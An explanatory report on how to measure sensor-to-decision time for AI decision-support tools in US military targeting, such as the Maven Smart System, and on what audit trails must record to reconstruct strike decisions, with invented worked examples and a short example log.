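# Sensor-to-Decision Time and Audit Trails as Measures of Military AI

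## What is a military decision loop, and where does AI enter it?

A military decision loop is the repeated sequence in which an armed force observes a situation, interprets it, decides what to do and acts, with the results informing the next round. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now performs parts of that sequence, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, ranking them as possible targets, or proposing which aircraft to send against them. To judge whether such software helps, armed forces often measure sensor-to-decision time, the time from a sensor's observation to the recorded human decision based on it. They get this number from an audit trail, a time-ordered record of data, system outputs and human actions that lets someone reconstruct the decision later. Most of the public evidence and vocabulary on both sensor-to-decision time and audit trails is American.

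### Command and control

*Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, defines command and control as a commander's use of authority to direct assigned forces in carrying out a mission. Much of this is information work. Staff collect reports, work out where everyone is, give a commander options and pass down the resulting orders. One such activity is targeting, which means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each.

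The best-known model of the loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who divided it into four parts: observe, orient, decide and act. For example, a radar operator sees an unknown aircraft (observe). Staff compare its course and speed with flight plans, recent intelligence and their expectations of the enemy (orient). A commander chooses to send a fighter to look (decide), and the fighter takes off (act). Its pilot's report begins the next round. Orienting is the hardest part to see from outside because most of it happens in people's heads, and a mistake there affects every later step. Pentagon briefings on command and control use a shorter version, "sense, make sense, and act", which has no separate word for deciding.

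Commanders want the loop to run fast because targets move and opponents have loops of their own. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives examples such as an enemy leader leaving a compound and enemy troops moving to flank friendly ones. A slow decision loses the leader as a target and may lose the friendly troops. GAO says good command and control lets commanders act "before enemies can anticipate and react". The Air Force also expects reaction time to fall greatly when commanders settle objectives, priorities and guidance before any target appears, so a well-rehearsed staff could get faster without new software.

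### The kill chain

For strikes, the US military divides the loop more finely, into six steps called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The wording dates to October 1996, when Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" were added later. In current Air Force doctrine, the steps work as follows.

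- Find: sensors detect something that may be a target. Commanders' priorities determine where the sensors look, and the step ends when staff nominate a detection for closer study.
- Fix: staff turn further sensors on it, establish what it is and locate it precisely enough to attack. They also estimate its window of vulnerability, the period in which an attack could work.
- Track: sensors keep the target under continuous observation. If they lose it, the staff go back to fixing it, and sometimes to finding it.
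- Target: staff choose the desired effect and the weapon, check the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the likely collateral damage, and obtain approval to attack. This can be the longest step.
- Engage: staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it.
- Assess: sensors gather evidence of what the attack did, and staff may recommend another.

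The most important human decision for sensor-to-decision time is the approval within the "target" step. The doctrine does not require the steps in the chain to run strictly one after another. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once, and the Air Force advises staff to run steps in parallel when time is short. The six steps also cover non-lethal action, such as jamming or an airdrop.

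The Air Force uses this chain for dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that were not planned into that day's orders. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, normally for operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. For a missile launcher that has just driven out of a shed, the time from detection to approval reflects how quickly people and software worked, but for a bridge that has been on a target list for three days, it mostly reflects the planning calendar.

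### CJADC2 and the swivel chair

The sensor that detects a target and the commander who must decide about it often belong to different services, whose computers often cannot exchange data. GAO describes the usual remedy in US operations centres as "swivel chair" work. Analysts read data from several systems on several screens, assess them and type them by hand into yet another system, partly because the sources differ in format or level of secrecy. Retyping takes time and can introduce errors, such as a wrong coordinate. It can also damage the record, because the new entry may show when the analyst typed it instead of when the sensor made the observation.

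With integrated data, the systems share information and the analyst works from one picture. GAO gives an example from US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East. Planners there used to get information from operations staff, gather logistics information separately, and combine the two in documents and slides to see whether a course of action (a proposed plan for a military problem) was feasible. After the Pentagon connected two large data systems, a planner could see a supply problem as soon as a plan created one and adjust the plan immediately. Integration also comes before AI in practice. GAO reports that the Department of Defense, in its own modernisation strategy, concedes that its organisations cannot use AI effectively to sort the volume of data coming into these centres.

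Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the department's concept for getting from the first arrangement to the second. It covers data and decisions across the services, across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, and with allies. The department set out the concept's goals in 2019 and added "Combined" to the name in 2023 to bring in partner nations. CJADC2 is supposed to guide how the services connect their existing systems and choose new ones, but it is not itself a system. The services do the work in separate efforts, such as the Army's Project Convergence, the Navy's Project Overmatch and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System.

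CJADC2's early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful, and Pentagon briefing papers list "primarily sensor-to-shooter" among the things that CJADC2 is not. A requirements document of October 2024 names 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. They include tracking targets continuously, generating courses of action, managing rules of engagement, monitoring whether orders have achieved their objectives, and sharing data with allies. A shorter time from sensor to decision would help with only some of these functions. GAO found no framework for tracking progress towards CJADC2 as a whole.

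### One observation on its way through Maven

The Maven Smart System is the most widely used American software of this kind. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a government-owned platform, developed by the data company Palantir, that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. It began in April 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (March 2026), Google was the first technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

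Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher leaving a shed. AI can act on that observation at five points before a commander sees a recommendation.

The first is detection, in which computer vision models trained on millions of labelled images search the video and classify what they find. According to Tom's Hardware, yellow boxes on a Maven screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. If the model misses a launcher, people may never see it unless an analyst happens to be watching the same video.

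The next step is fusion, in which the software links the yellow box to other evidence about the same object, such as a radar track and an intercepted radio signal. Staff then see one launcher supported by three sources. Palantir's public demonstrations show Maven drawing on more than 150 sources. Agreement between sources can strengthen an identification, and under US targeting doctrine, AI is expected to help with such cross-checks. A wrong link makes an identification less reliable because it attaches good evidence to the wrong truck.

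Software can then rank the launcher against everything else on the screen by the commander's stated priorities, the threat it poses and how long it is likely to stay in reach. In April 2025, the Air Force tested AI for a related task in the first of a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the tools had to work out which actions against an object were possible, permissible and desirable.

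The next step is matching weapons to the target. Staff who do this by hand weigh each aircraft's position, fuel and munitions, as well as the weather, the range and the enemy's defences. Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. The second DASH exercise dealt with this task, and the third dealt with drafting whole courses of action, the last of the five points. For the launcher, a course of action might combine a strike aircraft, a second aircraft to jam the air defences and a route around a storm.

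A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves, changes or rejects the proposal. The Air Force team behind DASH has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control to work out which suit a machine and which suit a person. A single recorded approval therefore depends on many smaller choices, some of them made by software.

### Who uses Maven

Maven's user base has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. He attributed the growth to the war with Iran (Operation Epic Fury) and demand from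 every command (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced a licence, effective 1 October, that opens Maven to all its commands, including reserves. Previously, only certain units had access, and only over the military's network for secret data. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025.

These user counts are imprecise. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, two months after the date for which Mazol claims 50,000. One figure may count active users and the other account holders, but neither source defines its count. Not every user works on targets. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and the Marines have moved their routine situation reports into it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven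 has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. If so, users have fewer screens to switch between.

Stanley also credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. That is a throughput of about 340 targets a day, which does not show how long anyone spent on each one.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the human's place

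Maven is a decision support system, meaning software that detects, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon can act without that decision. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last reissued in January 2023, defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An official said in June 2026 that the Pentagon's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report.

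The definition depends only on whether an operator has to intervene, however much the software has already shaped the operator's choice. A system that finds the launcher, ranks it first and proposes the weapon still counts as decision support if a person gives the approval.

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are meant to describe the person's role more precisely, but officials define them differently. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps create the decision, whereas with a human on the loop, the computer does all the recommending, prioritising and sequencing for a person "who will then just make some final decisions". The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine of April 2026, which is not public but which Bloomberg reviewed, instead calls a system "human in the loop" if a human initiates actions. It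 foresees a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which many people would call "on the loop".

Neither phrase defines what the rules require. The same Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the directive at the Pentagon when it was last revised, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy has no such requirement for weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

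Under Ohlund's definition, a human on the loop still makes a final decision, and a log can record when. Under the other definition, AI initiates the action and a person only monitors it, so there may be no human decision to record unless the person steps in. Without one, sensor-to-decision time has no end point.

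## When does the clock start and stop?

When a person records a decision, an evaluator can calculate sensor-to-decision time from the time of that entry and the time of the sensor's observation. But software may greatly speed up one part of the process while leaving another unchanged, so the evaluator also needs the times of the events in between to tell which part got faster.

### Seven timestamps

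If a drone films a missile launcher leaving a shed and the case ends in a strike, a full log of the case contains seven timestamps.

- Observation (t0): the drone's camera records the launcher.
- Data arrival (t1): the video reaches the computer that will process it.
- AI output (t2): the software puts a recommendation in the reviewer's queue. Without AI, the matching event is an analyst finishing the same product by hand.
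- Item opened (t3): the reviewer brings the recommendation up on screen.
- Decision recorded (t4): the reviewer approves, changes or rejects it.
- Order received (t5): the weapon's crew or control system gets the order.
- Effect (t6): the weapon hits, or the jamming begins.

Sensor-to-decision time is t4 − t0, and it has four parts:

sensor-to-decision time = transmission (t1 − t0) + processing (t2 − t1) + waiting (t3 − t2) + review (t4 − t3)

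If all the timestamps belong to the same item, the middle ones cancel out and the parts add up to the total. What happened during each part is less certain. *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter* (Hew, 2017), an Australian defence science report, models measuring, tracking, deciding and acting as activities that run in parallel. An artillery observer, for example, keeps watching while the guns fire. Similarly, a reviewer may have watched the drone's video for ten minutes before the recommendation appears, so that some of the examination took place during "processing". Another reviewer may open the item and then answer the phone. Review time therefore measures how long the item was open before the decision, and the reviewer may have spent more or less time than that thinking about it.

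The end point also needs care, because one strike can involve several approvals. US Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002) includes procedures from US Forces Korea with separate worksheets for nominating a target, authorising its prosecution and clearing the execution. Stopping the clock at authorisation will give a shorter time than stopping it at clearance for the same strike.

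### Is there an official definition?

A short search found no public official definition of sensor-to-decision time, although the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms or its list of joint tasks may contain one. Official descriptions of the goal tend not to specify an interval. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) puts "information and decision advantage" among the department's top priorities. A commentary in War on the Rocks quotes the department's aim of delivering information advantage "at the speed of relevance". The official definition of "time-sensitive targets", as quoted by U.S. Joint Forces Command, also gives no number. It covers targets that need an immediate response because they endanger friendly forces, or because they are valuable and will soon be gone.

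Without agreed start and stop points, two programmes can both report five minutes and mean different things. Agreeing on those points would not require setting one deadline for everything, and there is good reason for deadlines to differ. An older naval study by the National Academies discusses the "acceptable time late" of a weapon's information as something that depends on the target. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring CJADC2's progress, and such a framework would be an obvious place to define the start and stop points.

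### A worked example

The invented times below track the launcher through an operations centre before the centre had AI, and then with each of two AI systems. One system leaves the reviewer little time with the recommendation, and the other leaves much more. The figures in brackets are seconds since the previous event.

| Event | Before AI | Short-review system | Long-review system |
|---|---|---|---|
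| Observation | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| Data arrival | 10:02:00 (120) | 10:02:00 (120) | 10:02:00 (120) |
| Recommendation ready | 10:17:00 (900) | 10:02:20 (20) | 10:02:20 (20) |
| Item opened | 10:27:00 (600) | 10:04:00 (100) | 10:02:20 (0) |
| Decision recorded | 10:30:00 (180) | 10:05:00 (60) | 10:05:00 (160) |
| Sensor-to-decision time | 1,800 seconds | 300 seconds | 300 seconds |

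With the short-review system, the centre decides 6 times faster when the clock starts at the observation (1,800 ÷ 300). It decides 4.9 times faster if the clock starts when the recommendation is ready (780 ÷ 160), and 3 times faster if it starts when the reviewer opens the item (180 ÷ 60). Starting at data arrival gives 9.3 times, because that leaves out the two minutes of transmission, which the software cannot shorten. A supplier who timed only the processing could advertise a gain of 45 times. All of these figures are correct, so a claim that a system is "six times faster" means little unless it names the events that start and stop the clock.

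Of the 1,500 seconds saved, 880 came from faster processing, 500 from shorter waiting and 120 from shorter review. If the reviewer had still taken the original three minutes, the total would have been 420 seconds, more than four times faster than before. If the clock starts when the reviewer opens the item, the threefold gain comes entirely from the reviewer spending less time on the recommendation.

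The long-review system also takes 300 seconds, but it sends the recommendation immediately to a free reviewer, who has 160 seconds to examine it, almost as long as before AI. Timing from the AI output doesn't distinguish the two systems, because both take 160 seconds from there to the decision. Only the timestamp for opening the item distinguishes them, and an evaluator might easily leave it out because the total doesn't depend on it.

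### Sensor-to-shooter, model response and planning time

Sensor-to-shooter time includes time after the decision. In the strictest use, it stops when the weapon's crew receives the order (t5), but many writers include the attack itself. Eshel (2022), in *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs*, describes the cycle as the whole process of carrying out an attack, weapons included. In the worked example, suppose the order takes 30 seconds to arrive and the aircraft needs another 20 minutes to reach the launcher and hit it. The decision is reached six times faster, but the time from observation to effect only roughly halves, from 3,030 seconds to 1,530.

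In *Sensor to Shooter Timeline Equation*, a briefing from the US Army office in charge of tactical missiles, Cannon (2004) starts the clock when the sensor senses the target and stops it when the munition functions. In the briefing's example, an observer calls for a missile against a vehicle about 40 kilometres from the launcher. Command takes 20 seconds, the launcher another 20 and the flight 240, for a total of 280 seconds. Halving the command time would shorten the whole sequence by less than 4%.

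The briefing also gives a formula for what delay costs in accuracy:

total error = √(location error² + (velocity error × time)² + delivery error²)

The location error is how far off the sensor's fix may be, the velocity error is how far off its estimate of the target's speed may be, and the delivery error is how far the missile may land from its aimpoint. Cannon assumes 10 metres for location, 10 metres for delivery and 1.2 metres per second for velocity. After 280 seconds, the total error is 336 metres. For a parked vehicle, the error doesn't grow with time and stays at 14 metres. A faster decision therefore improves accuracy only against moving targets, and even then a missile with its own seeker can make up for much of the delay. The seeker in this example searches an area more than 900 metres across.

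Model response time is much narrower, covering only the time the software takes to turn an input into an output. It is at most the processing part (t2 − t1), and can be shorter if the data have to wait for a free computer or staff have to convert them first.

Planning time often doesn't start with a sensor observation. The *Command and Control Measures of Effectiveness Handbook* (Bornman, 1993), a US Army analysis guide, defines "time from mission to order" as the time between a headquarters receiving a mission from above and issuing its own order to the units below. A sensor observation may have come hours earlier, or there may not have been one. *A Systems Engineering Approach to Metrics Identification for Command and Control* (Wilcox, 2005) lists the speed of a decision separately from the time to develop a course of action. A tool that drafts courses of action in seconds shortens planning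 time, but the commander may still take just as long to choose one.

All of these measures can also leave out the work of connecting a sensor to a weapon. Hew distinguishes the speed at which a force can connect the two from the speed at which information then passes between them. A warship may need days to come within range of an observer on land, but once it reports that its guns are ready, the observer can send corrections within seconds. Armies and navies often position such pairs in advance where they expect targets, so that they can react within tens of seconds when one appears. A very short time may therefore result more from where the commander had already placed the guns than from any software.

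### Which observation, and whose clock?

A decision often rests on several sensors, so someone has to choose which observation starts the clock. If a drone films the launcher at 10:00, a radar picks it up at 10:03, an antenna intercepts its radio at 10:04 and the reviewer approves a strike at 10:05, the time is 300 seconds from the earliest observation and 60 from the latest. The first figure shows how long the force took to act on what it had, and the second shows how old its newest information was. Both are worth reporting, but an evaluator who times the old system from the earliest observation and the new one from the latest will find an improvement even if nothing has changed.

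For hitting a moving target, how recent the observation is matters more. Cannon points out that updating the missile in flight reduces the time term in the error formula, because a newer observation replaces the old one. With the briefing's figures, an update 20 seconds before impact would cut the error from 336 metres to about 28 without changing how long the commander took to decide, assuming the update is as accurate as the original fix.

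The sensor and the reviewer's computer also have separate clocks. If the drone's clock runs 90 seconds fast, it stamps the launcher at 10:01:30 instead of 10:00:00. Both invented totals then shrink by 90 seconds, to 1,710 and 210, and the gain rises from 6 times to 8.1. The saving remains correct at 1,500 seconds, which is a reason to publish it alongside the ratio. An error larger than the transmission time is easy to spot because the video appears to arrive before the camera recorded it, but a smaller error, such as the 90 seconds here, only makes the transmission look quicker. Waiting and review times are more reliable if one computer stamps all three events from the AI output to the decision.

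*Performance Measurement in C2 Systems*, a paper by Bayne and Paul for the US Navy's networking programme, requires every measurement to carry an absolute time, such as GPS time, and a value for the sensor's quality. An accurate clock does not solve the problem of "swivel chair" work, in which people retype data from one system into another. Protecting timestamps from later changes is a separate problem.

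### Averages and slow cases

A single time is a poor measure of a system that handles hundreds of items. The usual summaries are the mean, which is the sum of the times divided by the number of items, and the median, which is the middle time when they are sorted from shortest to longest.

A centre might decide 90 items in 200 seconds each and another ten in 1,200 seconds each, because those ten require the reviewer to call a lawyer. Its mean is 300 seconds and its median is 200. A second centre that takes 300 seconds over every item has the same mean but a worse median. If the targets stay in the open for ten minutes, however, the second centre decides all 100 items in time and the first misses ten. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of items are finished, captures this difference, at 1,200 seconds for the first centre and 300 for the second.

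The slow items are also unlikely to be a random sample. A reviewer who calls a lawyer or asks for a look from a second sensor probably has a case with civilians nearby or a doubtful identification. People outside the centre would most want to know about those cases, and the median doesn't reflect how long they took. Bayne and Paul ask for network delays as probability distributions, which show how often each length of delay occurs, and the same approach would suit the human parts of the process.

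The mean is still useful for breaking a total into parts, because the mean times for transmission, processing, waiting and review add up to the mean total. Medians generally do not add up this way. Suppose three items wait 10, 10 and 400 seconds and their reviews take 400, 10 and 10 seconds. The median wait and median review are both 10 seconds, but the totals are 410, 20 and 410, so the median total is 410. Adding up the medians of the four parts may therefore give a number far below the time a typical item took.

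Batches cause a different distortion. If a reviewer opens 20 recommendations together and approves them all after a minute, the log may show 60 seconds of review for each, although the reviewer had an average of only three seconds per item. To correct this, the evaluator needs to know how many items the reviewer had open at once. Observations can also arrive in batches. If a satellite sends down an hour of images in one pass, the oldest has a transmission time of an hour and the newest has almost none.

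### Items that nobody decided

The easiest way to make the average decision time look short is to time only the approved recommendations. Suppose a system produces 100 recommendations. Reviewers approve 60 after 300 seconds each and reject ten after 600 seconds. The other 30 expire unopened after 1,800 seconds because the target has gone.

The mean time is 300 seconds for approvals alone and 343 seconds with rejections included. The 30 expired items have no sensor-to-decision time because nobody made a decision. We know only that each would have taken more than 1,800 seconds, which statisticians call a censored observation. Counting each as 1,800 seconds puts the mean for all 100 items at no less than 780 seconds. The median would stay at 300 seconds in all three cases, so switching to medians does not solve the problem.

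It would be more accurate to report that reviewers decided 70% of the recommendations within ten minutes and never decided the other 30%. This requires a log of every item that entered the queue, including those nobody opened. Without that log, an overloaded centre can look fast if, for example, reviewers always take the newest item first, because the items they decide will have short times while the older ones expire.

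Army analysts faced this problem long before AI. Bornman defines "mean dissemination time" as the average time from the approval of an order until the last subordinate headquarters acknowledges it, and notes that users must agree on a rule for units that never receive the order. Another measure in the same handbook, the percentage of ordered actions that units begin on time, has a rule that counts any order without a stated time as on time, however long the unit delays. A headquarters could therefore raise its score by leaving times out of its orders.

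### Delay, backlog and throughput

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the time each item takes with the number of items a centre handles:

items in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

Over a long day, an evaluator can add up the minutes that every item spent in the system. This total equals the number of arrivals multiplied by the average time each item spent there. Adding up the number of items present at each minute must give the same total. Dividing both by the length of the day gives the law.

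At 30 items an hour and 1,800 seconds each, the centre without AI has an average of 15 items in progress. With AI, at 300 seconds each, the average falls to 2.5. But software that processes video faster may also find more items in it. If arrivals rise to 180 an hour, the staff again have an average of 15 items in progress, even though the centre completes six times as many an hour and each takes a sixth of the time.

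The law applies to each part of the process separately, so it also gives the number of reviewers needed. At 180 items an hour, the short-review system has an average of three items under review at any moment, which keeps three reviewers fully busy if each handles one item at a time. The long-review system keeps eight busy. It needs more than eight to avoid any waiting, because items arrive at uneven intervals and someone has to be free when two arrive together. The centre would therefore need at least five more people on every shift to spend an extra 100 seconds reviewing each item.

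Under the law, the 340 or so targets that US forces reportedly struck each day in Iran are consistent with many different delays. On average, about one target would have been in progress at a time if each spent five minutes in the system, and about 340 if each spent a day. Finding the actual delay would require either the timestamps or a count of the backlog.

Little's law holds for long-run averages in a system that keeps up with its work, and a system in battle may not keep up. Two reviewers who spend 60 seconds on each item can finish 120 an hour. If 180 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 60 an hour, and after one hour a new item has to wait 30 minutes, even though the software still takes 20 seconds. The reviewers can stop the growth by cutting each review to 40 seconds or by letting items expire. If they let items expire, the average time for decided items, which excludes the expired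 ones, may hardly change. Bayne and Paul expected battle conditions to make command-and-control measurements shift over time, so averages from one period may not hold for another. An evaluator should report a surge separately from a quiet night, because a combined average might not describe either one.

### What earlier analysts measured

Analysts were timing headquarters for decades before AI reached them, and they had separate terms for how quickly a system works and whether it helps. Bornman uses "measures of performance" for figures such as throughput and error rate, which describe the system's own behaviour and do not depend on the scenario. Measures of effectiveness describe how the system affects its surroundings in a particular scenario, compared with some standard. Above both are measures of force effectiveness, which show how well the force carries out its mission.

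It is unclear whether sensor-to-decision time is a measure of effectiveness or a measure of performance. Bornman gives reaction time as an example of a measure of effectiveness, but elsewhere dismisses elapsed planning time as only a measure of performance. The official glossary entries that Wilcox quotes use "effectiveness" only for results achieved in the mission and its tasks, and put speed under performance. A raw number of seconds fits better under performance, since it includes no standard for judging whether it is good or bad.

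The Army handbook's "time to decision ratio" divides the time a headquarters takes to approve its order by the total time from receiving the mission to the start of the action. A battalion that receives a mission at 06:00 for an attack at 18:00 and approves its order at 10:00 has used a third of the time. The Army's infantry school taught each headquarters to leave half of its available time to the level below, so a division with 24 hours would issue its order within 12 and its brigades would issue theirs within another 6. For sensor-to-decision time, the obvious standard is the target's window of vulnerability. Five minutes is quick if a launcher stays in the open for twenty minutes, but too slow if it drives off after four. The share of decisions made within the window would be more useful to a commander than the average time, although someone has to estimate the window and the enemy can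 change it.

The handbook lists 16 measures that earlier studies had used or proposed. Besides times, they include changes per order, the percentage of orders that subordinates asked someone to clarify, and the proportion of friendly units that their own side fired on by mistake. Bornman warns about the limits of many of them. Time from mission to order does not measure whether the order was sound, so it should not be used alone. Dissemination time should be paired with a measure of accuracy, and requests for clarification with a measure of speed, because a staff can write clearer orders by taking longer. The handbook does not state an official Army position, but its warning that relying on one or two measures puts an evaluation's conclusions at risk applies to AI with little change.

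It also warns against overstating the effect of a low-level change in the process. Analysts may feel pressure to show that a new procedure changed the outcome of a battle when it only saved staff time or equipment. Bornman considers such savings a good reason to adopt a procedure, as long as analysts report them as savings.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the US military, later arranged its measures in a similar pyramid. In *Command and Control*, Trask, Case and colleagues (2010) describe a version with network delay at the bottom and software performance above it. The quality and timeliness of decisions share the next level, and the top level covers losses and whether the campaign met its objectives. A faster network or model directly improves the lower levels, but this does not guarantee an improvement at the top.

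APL also built a tool to measure this in working air operations centres. Its Combined Air Operations Center (CAOC) Performance Assessment System collected the times of events in time-sensitive targeting from several of a centre's computer and communications systems. It displayed them against the steps of the kill chain in near real time and flagged departures from the normal procedure. Trask and colleagues wanted a fuller version that would also record computer load and downtime, which would help explain slow decisions. It would also record where military objects really were and where the decision makers believed them to be, so that an evaluator could see whether a fast decision was based on correct information.

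Instructors used the tool to review missions after Red Flag, a large US Air Force exercise in Nevada. Trask and colleagues report that it cut the time instructors spent reconstructing events by 75%. The figure comes from the tool's developers, who give no baseline, and it covers work done after the mission, not the speed of targeting decisions.

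## What must an audit trail record, and can it show afterwards what happened?

Seven timestamps are enough to calculate sensor-to-decision time and divide it into parts. Anyone who wants to know why an officer approved a strike also needs records of what the reviewer saw, which version of the software made the recommendation and how old the information behind it was. They also need some assurance that nobody has changed the records or left any out.

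### The records behind one decision

Existing lists of what to record differ. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), which deals with civilian computer security, lists the initial request, the user's identity, the data the software retrieved, the query it generated, any approvals, the results and what the analyst did with them. For military AI, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) adds the model's version, the rules that a request triggered and the outcome of the action. Neither list includes what the reviewer's screen showed. For a strike, a fuller list would cover the following.

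- Source data: the images, radar tracks, intercepts and database entries behind the recommendation, with the time of each observation. A database entry also needs the date when someone last checked it against newer evidence, since a recent edit may only have corrected the spelling.
- Processing steps: every conversion, detection and link between sources, including the ones that failed.
- Model: its exact version, its settings and the instructions it received.
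- Full output: all the options and their confidence scores, not only the one at the top.
- Screen: what the reviewer could see without clicking further.
- Human activity: who opened which item and which sources, when, and how many other items they had open.
- Changes: what the reviewer edited, with the earlier value.
- Decision: the approval, change or rejection, the authority behind it and the stated reason.

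An audit trail must record what the reviewer saw on screen as well as the system's output, because two displays can present the same output differently. One might show "missile launcher, 81%", while another might add "or fuel truck, 14%", which gives the reviewer a better reason to look again.

The log should also record who or what wrote the stated reason for a strike. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If staff accept the draft unchanged and the log does not show that software wrote it, an investigator may mistake it for the officer's own reasoning.

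### A short log

The invented log below tracks the missile launcher through the short-review system, where the reviewer has a minute to consider the recommendation. The last column lists the earlier entries that each entry builds on.

| Entry | Time | Made by | Contents | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Drone camera | Video of a truck leaving a shed | – |
| 2 | 10:02:00 | Centre's server | Video received | 1 |
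| 3 | 10:02:12 | Detection model 3.2 | Missile launcher 81%, fuel truck 14%, other 5% | 2 |
| 4 | 10:02:15 | Site database | Shed and yard: "military storage", last checked 14 months ago | – |
| 5 | 10:02:20 | Recommendation software 1.9 | Option A: strike, no civilians expected. Option B: send a second drone | 3, 4 |
| 6 | 10:04:00 | Reviewer | Opened the item. Screen showed option A and "launcher 81%" | 5 |
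| 7 | 10:04:35 | Reviewer | Opened the video | 2 |
| 8 | 10:05:00 | Reviewer | Approved option A with a smaller bomb, under delegated authority. Reason: "launcher visible" | 6, 7 |

The sensor-to-decision time, measured from entry 1 to entry 8, is 300 seconds and has the same four parts as before. The extra entries show that the reviewer had the video open for only the last 25 seconds and never opened the site record, and that option B was not on the screen.

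The log also contains a second, much longer delay. The recommendation relies on a 14-month-old record for the assumption that no civilians are in the yard. The 300 seconds are correct for the drone's video but do not include the age of that record.

### Provenance and clocks

The last column of the log records provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way. An investigator can follow it backwards from the approval, through the recommendation, to the video and the site record. If an analyst learns at noon that the yard has become a market, staff can also work forwards from entry 4, finding every recommendation that used it and stopping any resulting strikes that have not yet happened.

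A link in the audit trail shows only that one step received the output of another. The recommendation might have been the same without the site record, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the record influenced it. Retyping data from one system into another breaks the link, because the new entry has no recorded source unless the analyst adds one by hand.

The links also help expose wrong clocks, because an entry cannot be earlier than one it builds on, but errors too small to reverse that order stay hidden. If the drone's and the centre's clocks may each be off by up to two seconds, a measured time of five minutes could be from 296 to 304 seconds. That uncertainty hardly matters over five minutes but would matter a great deal for a process that takes five seconds.

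### Protecting the log from changes

The usual protection is append-only storage, which lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. To correct a mistake, they add a new entry that refers to the original, and both stay visible. Administrators can often get around this restriction. *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kafka, a widely used program for passing messages between systems, lets its operator delete messages and set how long they are kept.

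Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice construct other data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

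fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Suppose that after a bad strike someone changes entry 4 from "14 months ago" to "two months ago". The fingerprint of entry 4 no longer matches the copy stored with entry 5. Replacing that copy changes the fingerprint of entry 5, which then no longer matches the copy stored with entry 6, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later fingerprints in a fraction of a second, so the chain needs an outside copy of its latest fingerprint. If the centre sends the fingerprint of entry 8 to an inspector's office at 10:06, any later change to that entry or an earlier one will produce a fingerprint that differs from the inspector's. The copy also exposes the deletion of the last few entries, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still valid.

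A digital signature is evidence of who made an entry, but it identifies only the key that signed it. If three officers share one login, the signature does not show which of them approved the strike.

### Unaltered, complete and true

These methods protect a log's integrity, which means that nobody has altered its contents. An unaltered log can still mislead an investigator if relevant information is missing or if the entries were wrong in the first place.

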